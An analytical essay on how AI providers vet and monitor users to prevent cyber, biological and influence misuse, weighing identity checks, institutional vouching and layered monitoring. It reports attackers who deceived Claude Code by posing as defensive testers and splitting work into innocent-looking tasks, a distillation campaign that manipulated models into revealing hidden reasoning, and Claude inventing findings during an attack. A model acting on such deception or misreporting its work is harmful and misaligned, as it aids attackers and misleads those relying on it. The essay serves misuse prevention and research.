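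Objective criteria make decisions more consistent. Two reviewers should agree on whether a passport is genuine, but there is no such test for intent. OpenAI admitted in February that defensive and harmful work can look alike, and an objective check on the person doesn't make the work any easier to tell apart. Clear criteria also show malicious applicants what to prepare. The US government tried to avoid this problem with banks by leaving "suspicious" vague. OpenAI also keeps part of its process secret. Its support staff will neither override a failed verification nor explain the checks behind it. This secrecy makes the system harder to game, but an honest applicant may never learn what went wrong.

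In August 2026 OpenAI divided the programme, now called Daybreak Access, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives members its general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. Daybreak Red also covers offensive testing and includes models trained specially for security, according to The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels*. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* advises most companies to start with Blue, and Red requires separate approval.

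The identity-checking company Persona verifies individuals using a government ID and signals such as the health of the applicant's device (Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*). OpenAI rejects anyone under 18 and does not offer the programme in every region. Organisations identify themselves and describe their professional use through a separate process.

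Approval greatly expands what a user can do. In an internal OpenAI test, the restricted model GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of advanced security requests, compared with 1.5% for the standard GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model*. A malicious user approved by mistake would gain help that OpenAI withholds from ordinary users.

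Even after approval, members may work only on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test, and OpenAI can still block requests that look offensive or ambiguous. The newest restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval, and requests to it must come from an internet address on an approved list. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained the model to stay "within the scope that researchers set". This should keep the model from acting on other systems, but it does not help if the researcher lies about which systems are in scope.

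An identity check also cannot protect an account that a thief takes over later. OpenAI therefore requires individual members to sign in with a passkey, a login credential that replaces a password. The passkey is stored on a physical security key, and members can't copy it to another device. Biometric Update gives 1 September 2026 as the starting date, while OpenAI gave existing members until 1 October. Members who turn this protection off can lose their approval and have to verify their identity again.

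### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's publicly available models block most security work beyond everyday tasks such as reviewing and patching one's own code. Until October 2026, the company made exceptions through two programmes. Project Glasswing let organisations that secure critical software use the Mythos models. The original Cyber Verification Program relaxed safeguards on other models for vetted security teams. On 6 October, Anthropic combined the two into one programme with three tiers (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

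| Tier | Who can apply | What applicants must show | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Government ID, business registration for organisations, a description of the work, and account security | Incident response, malware analysis and confirming vulnerabilities |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | The same, plus evidence of professional security testing and stricter internal controls, including background checks | Authorised penetration testing and development of attack tools |
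| Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | The same controls and more, plus authority to test critical systems, in a review with the US government | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |

All three tiers include recent Mythos models, and their safeguards vary by tier. In June the government had let only about 100 organisations return to Mythos. An individual can now apply for a newer version by submitting an ID and a description of their work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

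Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the help page for applicants, prohibits in every tier mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a service until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with "stated malicious intent". The last rule applies only to people who state their intent.

Red Team Access requires evidence that is harder to fake than a written description. A testing firm can show a professional accreditation or a recent credit in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A small firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, at least two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent test report, contract document or client reference.

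Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Looking up credentials at their source would have stopped the GAO investigators who used forged licences. The programme relies more on trust for internal controls. The organisation attests that it runs background checks and manages its devices properly, and Anthropic's instructions do not mention inspections.

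Anthropic also considers who will benefit from the work, much as an end-user check does. A security company needs separate approval to use the programme for its clients. It may run the model on a client's systems and deliver a finished report, but the client may not prompt the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that customers can prompt directly. These rules avoid a weakness of export controls, which is that a chip maker may know only the first of several distributors.

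In October, Anthropic explained why it might refuse an organisation. Its reasons included the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or that a government could compel the organisation to share access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These are judgements about an organisation's circumstances, so an honest security firm could fail them even if nobody doubted its intent.

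### Checks on ordinary users and developers

Most users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, never apply for special access, but the company still asks some of them for identification. They show a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card to a camera and may also need to take a live selfie, which Persona uses to check that the document is theirs. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says a request may appear when someone tries to use certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons.

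In June 2026, when Anthropic was changing its privacy policy, a company spokesperson said the policy's ID requirement applies to a small subset of users whose accounts have been flagged but not banned, and is meant to let them appeal (SC Media, *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users*, 2026). Anthropic therefore checks these users' documents after their behaviour has raised suspicion. The check can show that a real person is behind the account, but not whether the suspicion was right.

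Anthropic says it uses identity documents only to confirm who someone is. It doesn't accept employee badges or student cards, so the check doesn't establish a person's occupation. The company also warns that it may ban people after they verify, for example for being under 18, living in an unsupported country or repeatedly breaking its rules. A document can help establish someone's age, but evidence that they broke the rules has to come from what the account did.

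OpenAI's requirement for government ID dates from April 2025, according to Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*. It applied to developers who build software on OpenAI's models. To unlock some of the more advanced models, someone from the developer's organisation has to show an ID, and one ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. That limit slows a banned developer who wants to return under a new company name. But the ID check verifies only one person, and many colleagues may use the same account.

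ChatGPT users may also have to take a selfie to confirm their age. OpenAI's software estimates users' ages, and an adult it mistakes for a minor can correct the error through Persona. This check protects children and has little to do with misuse by adults.

### Access to biological tools

Biology has no equally developed scheme. In August 2025, OpenAI announced that vetted customers in fields such as biodefence could apply for a less restricted version of GPT-5. Anthropic's programme changes only its security safeguards, so verified members who ask about virology face the same restrictions as anyone else. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse the right biology requests, reports that nobody has systematically deployed verification by institutional affiliation for AI biosecurity, although it exists in neighbouring fields. It lists obstacles including shared credentials, uneven oversight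 across institutions, and the difficulty of verifying intent as well as identity. It also suggests withholding some material about the most dangerous pathogens even from verified researchers.

Screening users matters more for specialised biological models than for chatbots. A protein-design model may take in one string of letters and return another, with no conversation in which the user might reveal a purpose. As *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out, such models have no representation of intent and can't refuse a request, so preventing misuse depends mostly on controls outside the model.

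Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, propose how those controls could work. Their plan has three parts:

- Researchers apply for access through their university, company or hospital, which confirms who they are and vouches for the project. The host, meaning whoever runs the model, decides which institutions to trust and sets higher standards for more dangerous models.
- The host compares the model's output with known pathogens and hazardous functions, and a person reviews suspicious results.
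- The host monitors each researcher's activity over time for anything inconsistent with the purpose they declared.

For example, a researcher developing an influenza vaccine will produce sequences that resemble a virus. The software flags them, a reviewer sees that they fit the declared project, and the work continues. If someone who said they were studying mitochondrial genomes produces the same sequences, the reviewer investigates further. The reviewer can compare behaviour with a declared purpose, which a content filter lacks. Feldman and colleagues want a human to decide before any host suspends a user.

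### Are institutions better judges than model hosts?

Feldman and colleagues conclude that screening biological designs is not enough and that a host should also ask whether it trusts the user. Comparing sequences finds known pathogens but can miss new ones, and nobody can yet reliably predict from a sequence whether it will be dangerous. A host sees only what a user types, while a research institution has interviewed and trained that person and reviews their projects for safety and ethics. Most designs also need laboratory work before they have any effect, so legitimate users usually have an institution already. Independent researchers could find one to sponsor them, and it would be a warning sign if every institution refused.

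Institutions would also have a reason to vouch carefully, because a model's host could cut off everyone at an institution that repeatedly vouched for people who misused the model. US law already delegates similar decisions. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls dangerous pathogens and toxins, the government identifies people who may not have access, and registered laboratories control who handles the materials day to day.

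This is a good argument that institutions know more about researchers than hosts do, but a less convincing one that they know researchers' intent. Universities hire people mainly for their scientific ability, and a safety committee that reviews planned experiments may never see what a researcher does on a computer. The threat of losing access could also give an institution a reason to keep quiet if it discovers misuse by one of its own researchers. And since an institution loses little by refusing an honest applicant, it may turn down people with unusual projects.

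Banks have been poor at working out what customers intend, although Feldman and colleagues call financial compliance a "proven model". The Global Shell Games results also cast doubt on finance's ability to detect well-resourced people who hide behind complex ownership, an ability that Feldman and colleagues find reassuring. Their proposal has not had a similar trial.

Feldman and colleagues also acknowledge that the scheme cannot work for open-weight models, that a government could set up a front institution, and that a researcher with a genuine post could misuse a model slowly and carefully. They think the scheme would be most effective at deterring lone actors.

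### What a passed check proves

A provider that properly checks an identity document can tie an account to a particular person, which makes a ban last. A banned user who needs only an email address to register can return within minutes, but a provider that has seen their passport and face can recognise them when they try again. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) made an early case for such know-your-customer (KYC) checks, arguing that they would let hosts attribute misuse to specific users.

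How much a lasting ban achieves depends on how often the offender returns and how often the provider notices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fraudster plans 50 schemes and the provider has a 20% chance of detecting and stopping each one. If the fraudster can open a new account after every ban, about 40 schemes will succeed on average. If the first ban is final, only about four will. With a detection rate of 2%, about 31 schemes succeed under a final ban and 49 without one, so verifying identity helps much less when monitoring is weak. A final ban doesn't reduce the chance of success for someone who needs the model for a single attack, because that person gains nothing from a new account.

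A ban also normally applies to only one provider. Feldman and colleagues propose that biological hosts share a list of people and institutions they have excluded, so that a person banned by one can't simply move to another. They also propose that hosts refuse anyone who is on a government list, such as a list of sanctioned people or terrorist groups, or who has been convicted under biological weapons laws. Banks' experience with sanctions lists suggests that very few applicants would match.

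After an attack, a verified account gives investigators a name to start from. Bank records have been most useful to investigators who already had a suspect, and AI records should be useful in the same way. The prospect of being identified will deter some people, especially those with a career to lose, but not those who expect to die in the attack or who live where the police will not pursue them.

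These checks reveal little about a person who has not yet done anything wrong. By Bayes' rule, passing a check multiplies the odds that someone is malicious by the share of malicious applicants who pass, divided by the share of honest applicants who pass. In the earlier example of 20,000 applicants, 20 of them malicious, if 95% of the honest applicants and 60% of the malicious ones pass, the provider approves 18,981 honest people and 12 malicious ones. The malicious share falls from one in 1,000 applicants to about one in 1,600 approved users, and the provider turns away 999 honest people. For the share to fall to one in 10,000, the check would have to stop about 90% of the malicious applicants.

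Strong credentials can even indicate greater risk, because the people best able to misuse a capability often have them. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked for two decades at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. Ivins died before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

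If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins mailed the 2001 anthrax letters, the attacker would have passed every check in *Know Your Scientist*. Ivins's identity and post were genuine, and he worked at a respected institution. Even monitoring his use of a model might have revealed nothing, since questions about anthrax would have matched his stated purpose of improving an anthrax vaccine.

A person's aims can also change after approval. OpenAI and Anthropic can withdraw access at any time, but they need a reason to review someone they have already approved. Repeating the identity check would not provide one, because a person who becomes angry or desperate still has the same identity documents.

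Finally, the person who passed the check may not be the person using the account. Physical security keys make it much harder to steal an account remotely, but they do little to stop a member from lending or selling access, since the member can hand over the key too. Anthropic's requirement that Red Team members work on devices their employer controls makes lending riskier, because the employer might notice.

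### Individuals and organisations

A provider can check more about an organisation than about an individual. Organisations have a registration, a public address, clients and sometimes an accreditation, all of which take time and money to fake. They also supervise their staff and may lose contracts if an employee causes harm. Anthropic therefore limits individuals to Defense Access, however skilled they are, so an independent researcher who specialises in offensive testing can't get the tools available to an average employee of a large testing firm.

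When a provider vets an organisation, it hands that organisation part of the decision about who gets access. For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks an in-house team for its leader's name and an approximate headcount, and the organisation then adds the team's members itself. Defense Access has no default limit on the number of members. On Anthropic's Team subscription for smaller organisations, approval applies to every user, whether or not they do security work. A passed check therefore establishes that the organisation is real, but the provider relies on the organisation's knowledge of its own staff to judge individual users.

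The number of people given access matters because even reputable organisations employ a few who would abuse it. Suppose one in 10,000 professional testers is malicious. If Anthropic approved 200 red teams of 75 people each, one or two of those 15,000 people would probably be malicious. Limiting team size reduces this number, as does giving each employee only the tier their work requires, which Anthropic advises.

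Vetting individuals lets the provider tie each account to a person it has checked and give access to people who have no employer to vouch for them. But an identity document and a description of someone's work are weak evidence. A provider could instead verify an organisation and then each member who uses the provider's most dangerous capabilities. That would make misuse easier to trace to one person, though an insider with a clean record would still pass the checks.

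### Do the schemes reduce misuse?

The best evidence so far is about the good that verified users do. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software found another 5,500 by October, and more than 33,000 of the total have so far been rated critical or high severity. These results support giving defenders access, and vetting made Anthropic willing to grant it. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it knew of no AI developer that yet had safeguards robust enough to release such a model to everyone.

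The number of vulnerabilities found does not show how many attackers the vetting kept out. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" but "meaningfully reduce the risk of harm" in combination with other safeguards, though it gives no figure for the reduction. Neither OpenAI's April announcement nor Anthropic's instructions for applicants report how many applicants the company refused or how many approved members it later caught misusing their access.

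Any effect on misuse would be hard to measure even with those numbers. Some malicious people never apply because they don't want to show a passport, and nobody can count them. Others get help elsewhere after being refused, so the scheme keeps them off one service without preventing an attack. Among approved members, the companies could count only those whose misuse they had noticed.

A provider could still measure how often its checks fail by copying the Global Shell Games experiment. It could hire outsiders to apply under invented identities, with weak or inconsistent evidence, and publish the share who were approved. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced plans in August 2026 to strengthen the barriers that keep unauthorised users out of its programme. Running the test before and after such a change would show whether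 fewer false applicants were approved, but it could not detect a real professional with a harmful plan.

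## Can patterns of use reveal a malicious user?

After approving a professional with genuine credentials, a provider can still monitor how that person uses the model. It can also monitor ordinary users, who never go through vetting. This monitoring can have five layers, which examine single messages, whole conversations, an account's history, links between accounts, and evidence that human investigators collect.

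### Five layers of monitoring

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a short comment complaining that a new data centre will raise electricity bills. A classifier that checks each message won't flag the request, because residents often write such comments. Message classifiers are fast and can block an openly harmful request before the model answers it.

A score for the whole conversation takes earlier messages into account. If the user asks for 40 versions of the comment, in the voices of a nurse, a retired farmer and so on, the request no longer looks like one resident's complaint, though the user could still be a teacher preparing a class exercise.

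An account's history connects conversations the user started separately. In this example, it might show 40 comments every weekday for two months, on whichever American policy was in the news. A history can also show that an account's use has suddenly changed, perhaps because someone stole the account, or that its use doesn't fit the purpose its owner declared.

The provider might compare accounts and find that 30 of them write similar comments, pay with the same card, start work within minutes of each other and connect through the same servers. No single account's history could show that one operator runs all 30.

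Human investigators can look beyond the provider's own records and might find the comments posted on social media under the names of people who don't exist. Without that evidence, the same pattern of use could have come from an honest advertising agency. Investigators can examine only a few cases, so they depend on the automated layers to pick the right ones.

Links between accounts can be much stronger evidence than other behavioural signals, because innocent users rarely share certain features with offenders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one user in 10,000 is malicious, and that half of malicious users and 1% of innocent ones connect through a particular privacy service. Using the service multiplies the odds that a user is malicious by 50, but about 200 of its users are still innocent for each malicious one. Suppose also that 20% of malicious accounts, but only one innocent account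 in 100,000, share a payment card with an account the provider has already banned. A shared card multiplies the odds by 20,000, so about two-thirds of the accounts it flags are malicious. Jonas and Harper recommended following links of this kind in counterterrorism, but the method requires a confirmed offender to start from.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into the networks of companies and government agencies. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators chose the targets and approved the most important steps, while Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

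The operators posed as employees of legitimate cybersecurity firms and falsely told Claude that it was doing defensive testing. Their software also gave Claude the work as separate technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. A classifier reading single messages therefore had little evidence of misuse to detect.

Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than any person could work. Software must have been sending them, but that does not prove the user meant harm, since an authorised security test with the same kind of software would look similar. The choice of targets was stronger evidence of malice. The group went after about 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies,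 and it is hard to believe that one testing firm had permission from all of them.

By the time Anthropic intervened, the group had broken into a handful of the 30 targets and had started extracting data. Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it identified them and warning the affected organisations. Some of the group's difficulties came from Claude's errors rather than from monitoring. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

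Anthropic now asks for proof from organisations that want its models for penetration testing, so an unsupported claim to work for a security firm should no longer be enough. But vetting doesn't help when an attacker uses someone else's account.

### Stolen accounts and faster attacks

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operation, which the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which attackers used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. API keys are credentials that let a company's software use an AI model at the company's expense. The attackers, who had stolen keys during their break-ins, were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. Checking the identity of the key's owner could not have exposed them, because the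 owner was a genuine business. The provider's best chance of detecting them was to notice a large change in how the key was being used.

Some of these attacks took only hours. The attackers broke into one software company and stole its data in bulk on the same day. At another organisation, they went from a single stolen credential to full control of its cloud systems in about three hours. Monitoring that takes a day to bring a case to an investigator is too slow to save these victims, but it can protect later ones, since the same people attacked one organisation after another.

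One of the attackers also claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had infiltrated and extorted. Companies pay these rewards to outsiders who report security flaws. The same person had therefore looked for flaws in the same systems both to report them for a reward and to extort the companies. Even a complete record of the technical work might not have shown which purpose the attacker had on a given day.

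### Influence operations

An influence operation is an attempt to sway public opinion by people who hide who they are. OpenAI's reports on operations it has disrupted describe some of the signs that expose these users. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described a group of accounts that originated in Russia and promoted the International Burke Institute, which called itself an "expert community" and claimed to be based in Israel. The difference in location was a reason for suspicion, though a real institute might also hire a publicist in another country.

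A campaign that OpenAI disclosed in June left more evidence. According to OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026), the accounts wrote comments and drew political cartoons criticising US technology policy and tariffs. They prompted ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese and connected through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. Neither fact is good evidence of bad intent, because many innocent people do both. But the users also had ChatGPT edit their work reports, and OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) notes that these reports revealed how the operation tried to stay hidden. An internal report written for a superior is about the best evidence of intent a provider can get. By then, an account that was probably fake had already posted an AI-edited image of a data centre on the social network X.

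A single provider may see only part of the evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that malicious activity is seldom limited to one platform, and that operators sometimes use different AI models for different parts of the work. A company that saw only the translation or only the code might have no reason to suspect anything.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models, but a competitor can use it to copy a model without permission. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract its models' "protected reasoning", the internal record a model makes while working through a task. OpenAI withholds this record from users, partly because it would help others reproduce the model's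 abilities. The operators manipulated the models into revealing the reasoning, without breaking into a database or defeating the encryption.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* explains how a provider can recognise distillation campaigns. A typical prompt might ask the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. This is an ordinary request, but it becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Classifiers that read single messages or conversations have almost no chance of finding this pattern, and even an account's full history may look normal.

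OpenAI dates the earliest activity to the first week of July and announced the disruption on 30 September, so the campaign may have lasted up to three months. The company linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, but Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that it offered no hard evidence. A provider can be confident that many accounts are working together without being able to prove who controls them.

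Other campaigns have lasted much longer. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of distilling American models since at least late 2024. The agencies said the companies had made millions of requests and collected billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. But copying a model requires a very large number of answers, so stopping a campaign halfway still prevents much of the harm.

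### What the companies' reports leave out

The companies' reports cover only users they caught, and only the cases they chose to publish. Anthropic acknowledges that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. Such reports show that monitoring can catch sophisticated groups, but not what share of malicious users it catches, because nobody knows how many the companies missed.

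A larger sample has the same problem. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users no longer stand out for their technical skill, but for orchestration, or how well they organise AI systems to carry out an attack. But Anthropic had found these accounts through its own automated safeguards and investigations. If those methods are better at detecting orchestrated attacks than quieter ones, orchestrated attacks will be overrepresented in the sample.

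Anthropic has since updated its classifiers to look for the warning signs it found in these accounts. This should help it catch similar users, but may do little to catch those who behave differently. Orchestration may also become a weaker signal as more ordinary programmers use teams of AI agents.

The same selection effect may make offenders look more careless than they are. An operator who asks ChatGPT to polish a report about staying hidden is likely to appear in one of OpenAI's publications, while one who writes the report without help is not.

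A provider could use outside evidence to estimate how much misuse it misses. Suppose police, victims and other companies identify 50 malicious accounts without the provider's help, and the provider has already banned 20 of them. Its recall for accounts of that kind would be about 40%. Its recall across all malicious accounts would probably be lower, because outsiders are most likely to notice conspicuous misuse, which the provider is also most likely to catch. A provider could also pay testers to imitate misuse and count how many of them its monitoring detects.

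### Tests in which researchers know who is malicious

Researchers avoid the selection problem by creating the misuse themselves. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that harm is hard to detect in single prompts when it is spread over innocuous requests. Giving a large model each user's most suspicious past requests raised its detection score from 0.71 to 0.86. The score is the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen malicious case above a randomly chosen innocent one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

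A smaller model that Brown and colleagues trained for the task improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. A history seems to help most when the model reading it is good at finding what many requests have in common. Even at 0.86, the detector would rank an innocent user above a malicious one 14% of the time, which is a lot when innocent users outnumber malicious ones by thousands to one. The test also assumed that the provider could link every request to the user who made it. Identity checks make monitoring more useful because people who can't easily open new accounts build up longer histories.

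The timing of a flag matters as well as its accuracy. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) found that most of their monitors detected between 78% and 96% of misuse spread over several requests. They counted the first flag as well timed if it came between the AI agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. This happened in only 14% to 50% of cases, and in most of the others the flag came too early.

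An early flag is less of a problem than a late one if the provider responds by looking more closely. Pramod and colleagues examined some early flags and found that many fell on preparatory steps. But they had allowed the monitors to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations, which would mean up to 100,000 false alarms for every million harmless conversations. A provider can't interrupt that many people because they might be preparing something.

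The monitors also flagged many conversations in which the agent had refused to help. Pramod and colleagues count a flag as a false alarm if the agent refused from the first harmful step, since it then did nothing harmful. That makes sense for a monitor meant to stop harmful actions. But for a provider trying to judge the user, a refused request is still evidence of what the user wanted. A provider therefore has to decide whether it is trying to stop harmful actions or judge users.

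### Asking a suspect questions

A provider that suspects a user could ask what the user is doing. Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Moderation by Interrogation*, tested this approach on AI agents modelled on those of Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and reply to each other. Some agents had instructions to take part honestly. Others had aims they were told to hide, such as advertising a product or getting other agents to reveal passwords.

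The moderator was also an AI model. It read an agent's post and then asked up to three questions, based on research on interviewing people. One was an unexpected question about how the agent chose where to post. Another asked for specific links it had shared. In the third, the moderator confidently stated that the agent was serving an outside goal and invited the agent to correct that claim. The moderator then calculated how probable each answer would be under each of five possible aims and used Bayes' rule to update its estimate of the agent's aim, rather than judging whether the answers sounded honest.

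The table compares this method with a moderator that read only the content. The unfamiliar communities are ones the researchers did not use to calibrate the method.

| Method | Malicious agents found, familiar communities | False alarms, familiar communities | Malicious agents found, unfamiliar communities | False alarms, unfamiliar communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading content alone | 50% | 5.5% | 54% | 9.2% |
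| Asking questions | 67% | 9.1% | 58% | 7.0% |

In familiar communities, questioning found about two-thirds of the malicious agents instead of half, but it also falsely accused more of the honest ones. A flag from the questioning moderator was slightly weaker evidence, multiplying the odds that an agent was malicious by about seven instead of nine. In a fairer comparison, with false-positive rates held equal at 5.5%, questioning still found 60% of the malicious agents, so the answers did contain useful information. In unfamiliar communities, questioning found only a few more malicious agents but raised fewer false alarms.

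The method still found 71% of malicious agents when the researchers told them to act innocent under questioning. That was slightly more than before, apparently because an agent that suddenly claims to be harmless doesn't answer as a genuine participant would. Another AI moderator, which judged the same kinds of answers directly, dropped from 64% to 53% because it tended to believe the denials.

Questioning probably wouldn't work as well on people. The agents ran on small language models, and the hidden instructions that set their aims also influenced every answer. A human fraudster can prepare a story, or truthfully describe a real job while leaving out what else the help is for. The moderator also didn't check whether the links an agent named were real, and Al-Lawati and colleagues found that dropping the request for specifics made almost no difference. A provider that checked a user's answers,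 for example by calling a client the user named, might learn more.

### Looking for hostile intent at airports

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tried for years to recognise hostile intent in airport passengers. Under a programme it expanded nationwide from 2007, officers watched passengers in security queues for signs of stress, fear or deception, and chatted with some of them. Passengers who showed enough of these signs got extra screening, and officers called the police if their suspicions grew.

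The programme had cost about $900 million by the time GAO reviewed it in *Aviation Security* (2013). GAO consulted four reviews covering more than 400 studies from the previous 60 years. The reviews found that people detect deception from behaviour about as well as chance, or slightly better.

GAO also found that officers applied the signs inconsistently, and those at some airports referred passengers for extra screening far more often than those at others. At 49 airports over two years, officers made about 61,000 referrals, which led to 365 arrests, or 0.6% of referrals. Arrests were a poor measure of success because police could make them for matters unrelated to aviation security, such as an outstanding warrant.

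GAO recommended limiting the programme's funding until TSA had scientific evidence that the signs worked. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes TSA, disagreed and cited its own 2011 study, in which officers picked out high-risk travellers more often than random selection did. GAO judged that study's methods too flawed to show whether the signs worked. Beating random selection is also a low standard when nearly everyone in the queue is harmless.

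The programme's basic weakness was that it looked for signs of nervousness, which is not part of a hijacking. A calm attacker shows none of these signs, while a traveller who is afraid of flying shows several. An AI provider, by contrast, can often watch the harmful activity itself. When the espionage group used Claude to search the networks of 30 organisations for weaknesses, the searching was a necessary part of the crime.

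Some of a provider's other signals, such as working at odd hours, using a VPN or writing in a particular language, are more like nervousness. They may be more common among offenders, but none is necessary for causing harm, and many innocent people do all three. A provider that relies on such signals should be able to produce the evidence that GAO asked TSA for. It could publish how often each signal appeared among users later confirmed to be malicious and among a random sample of other users, without naming the signals.

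### Which misuse leaves a pattern?

Repeated misuse is easier to detect because weak evidence accumulates. Suppose one user in 10,000 is malicious, and a malicious user is 1.2 times as likely as an innocent one to send each request observed. If the requests are independent pieces of evidence, five raise the chance that the user is malicious to only about one in 4,000, but fifty raise it to almost one in two.

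A user's requests aren't independent evidence of intent. All 50 of a penetration tester's requests may look suspicious for the same innocent reason, in which case the last 49 add very little. A long history helps most when it contains different kinds of evidence, such as a series of unrelated victims or a link to a banned account.

Monitoring is most likely to catch distillation, because copying a model takes many answers. Influence operations also need many posts and usually many accounts. Someone who breaks into one organisation after another leaves a long record, but each break-in may take only hours, so monitoring protects later victims better than the first. In all three cases, if the provider discovers that accounts presented as unrelated are connected, the attempt to hide the connection can itself become evidence.

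A single, brief misuse may leave no pattern. In January 2025, a man set off an explosion in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel after using ChatGPT. The attack left one person dead and seven injured. According to Brown and colleagues, the man never directly asked how to build a bomb. He asked about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Shooting enthusiasts ask similar questions, so even the closest monitoring could not have drawn a reliable warning from these few, though they look ominous in hindsight.

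The size of the record a user leaves also depends on how much skill the model has to supply. The novices in Active Site's laboratory trial worked for eight weeks, and a beginner relying on a model for a similar project would probably leave weeks of revealing conversations. A trained biologist might need only a few answers, all consistent with an ordinary job. If a user runs an unmonitored model, the provider has no record to examine.

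More capable models may also shorten the record that beginners leave. When a model could only give advice, a beginner had to ask a question at every step. An AI agent can now carry out many of the steps after a single instruction. The provider can still monitor what the agent does, but it may have hours instead of weeks to notice misuse, and much less of the user's own writing to infer intent from.

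## What do false alarms and lost privacy cost?

When a provider vets and monitors its users, some innocent people lose access they need for legitimate work. Nearly all innocent users give up some privacy, because the provider has to collect documents or conversations from everyone to find the few who mean harm.

### Approved researchers who lost access

On 19 August 2026, security researchers complained on OpenAI's developer forum that they had lost access to Daybreak Blue, the tier with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. One user in the thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* had passed verification only eight days earlier, and another had had access for more than a month. Several said they had received no warning.

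OpenAI replied that a technical issue had affected "a limited set of users", who would need to verify their identity again. Some users replied that verifying again also failed. One reported that OpenAI rejected applicants even after its identity-checking contractor, Persona, had accepted their documents, and that nobody could try again after three failures. In another thread, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user writes that support staff said OpenAI's error had ended the access, but that they could neither restore it nor change the new finding that the user was ineligible.

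People who got their access back had little reason to post, so the threads don't show how common these failures were. OpenAI's two explanations differ. The forum notice reads as if a fault had cut off eligible users. On its help page, OpenAI apologises for the error but says it corrected a fault in its verification process "and removed access from affected" accounts, which suggests that the fault may have let in people who did not qualify. Since the programme isn't available in every region, some researchers may have lost access because of where they live. They could not have learned this from the rejection message, which covers both a failed identity check and an ineligible account.

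There is little public data on how much legitimate work the companies block. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* warns developers that the company's systems may occasionally flag legitimate security work, or unrelated work, but gives no rate. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI's internal test found a wide gap between its standard and restricted models, which shows how much a specialist loses by failing the check. The test doesn't measure how many specialists fail the check.

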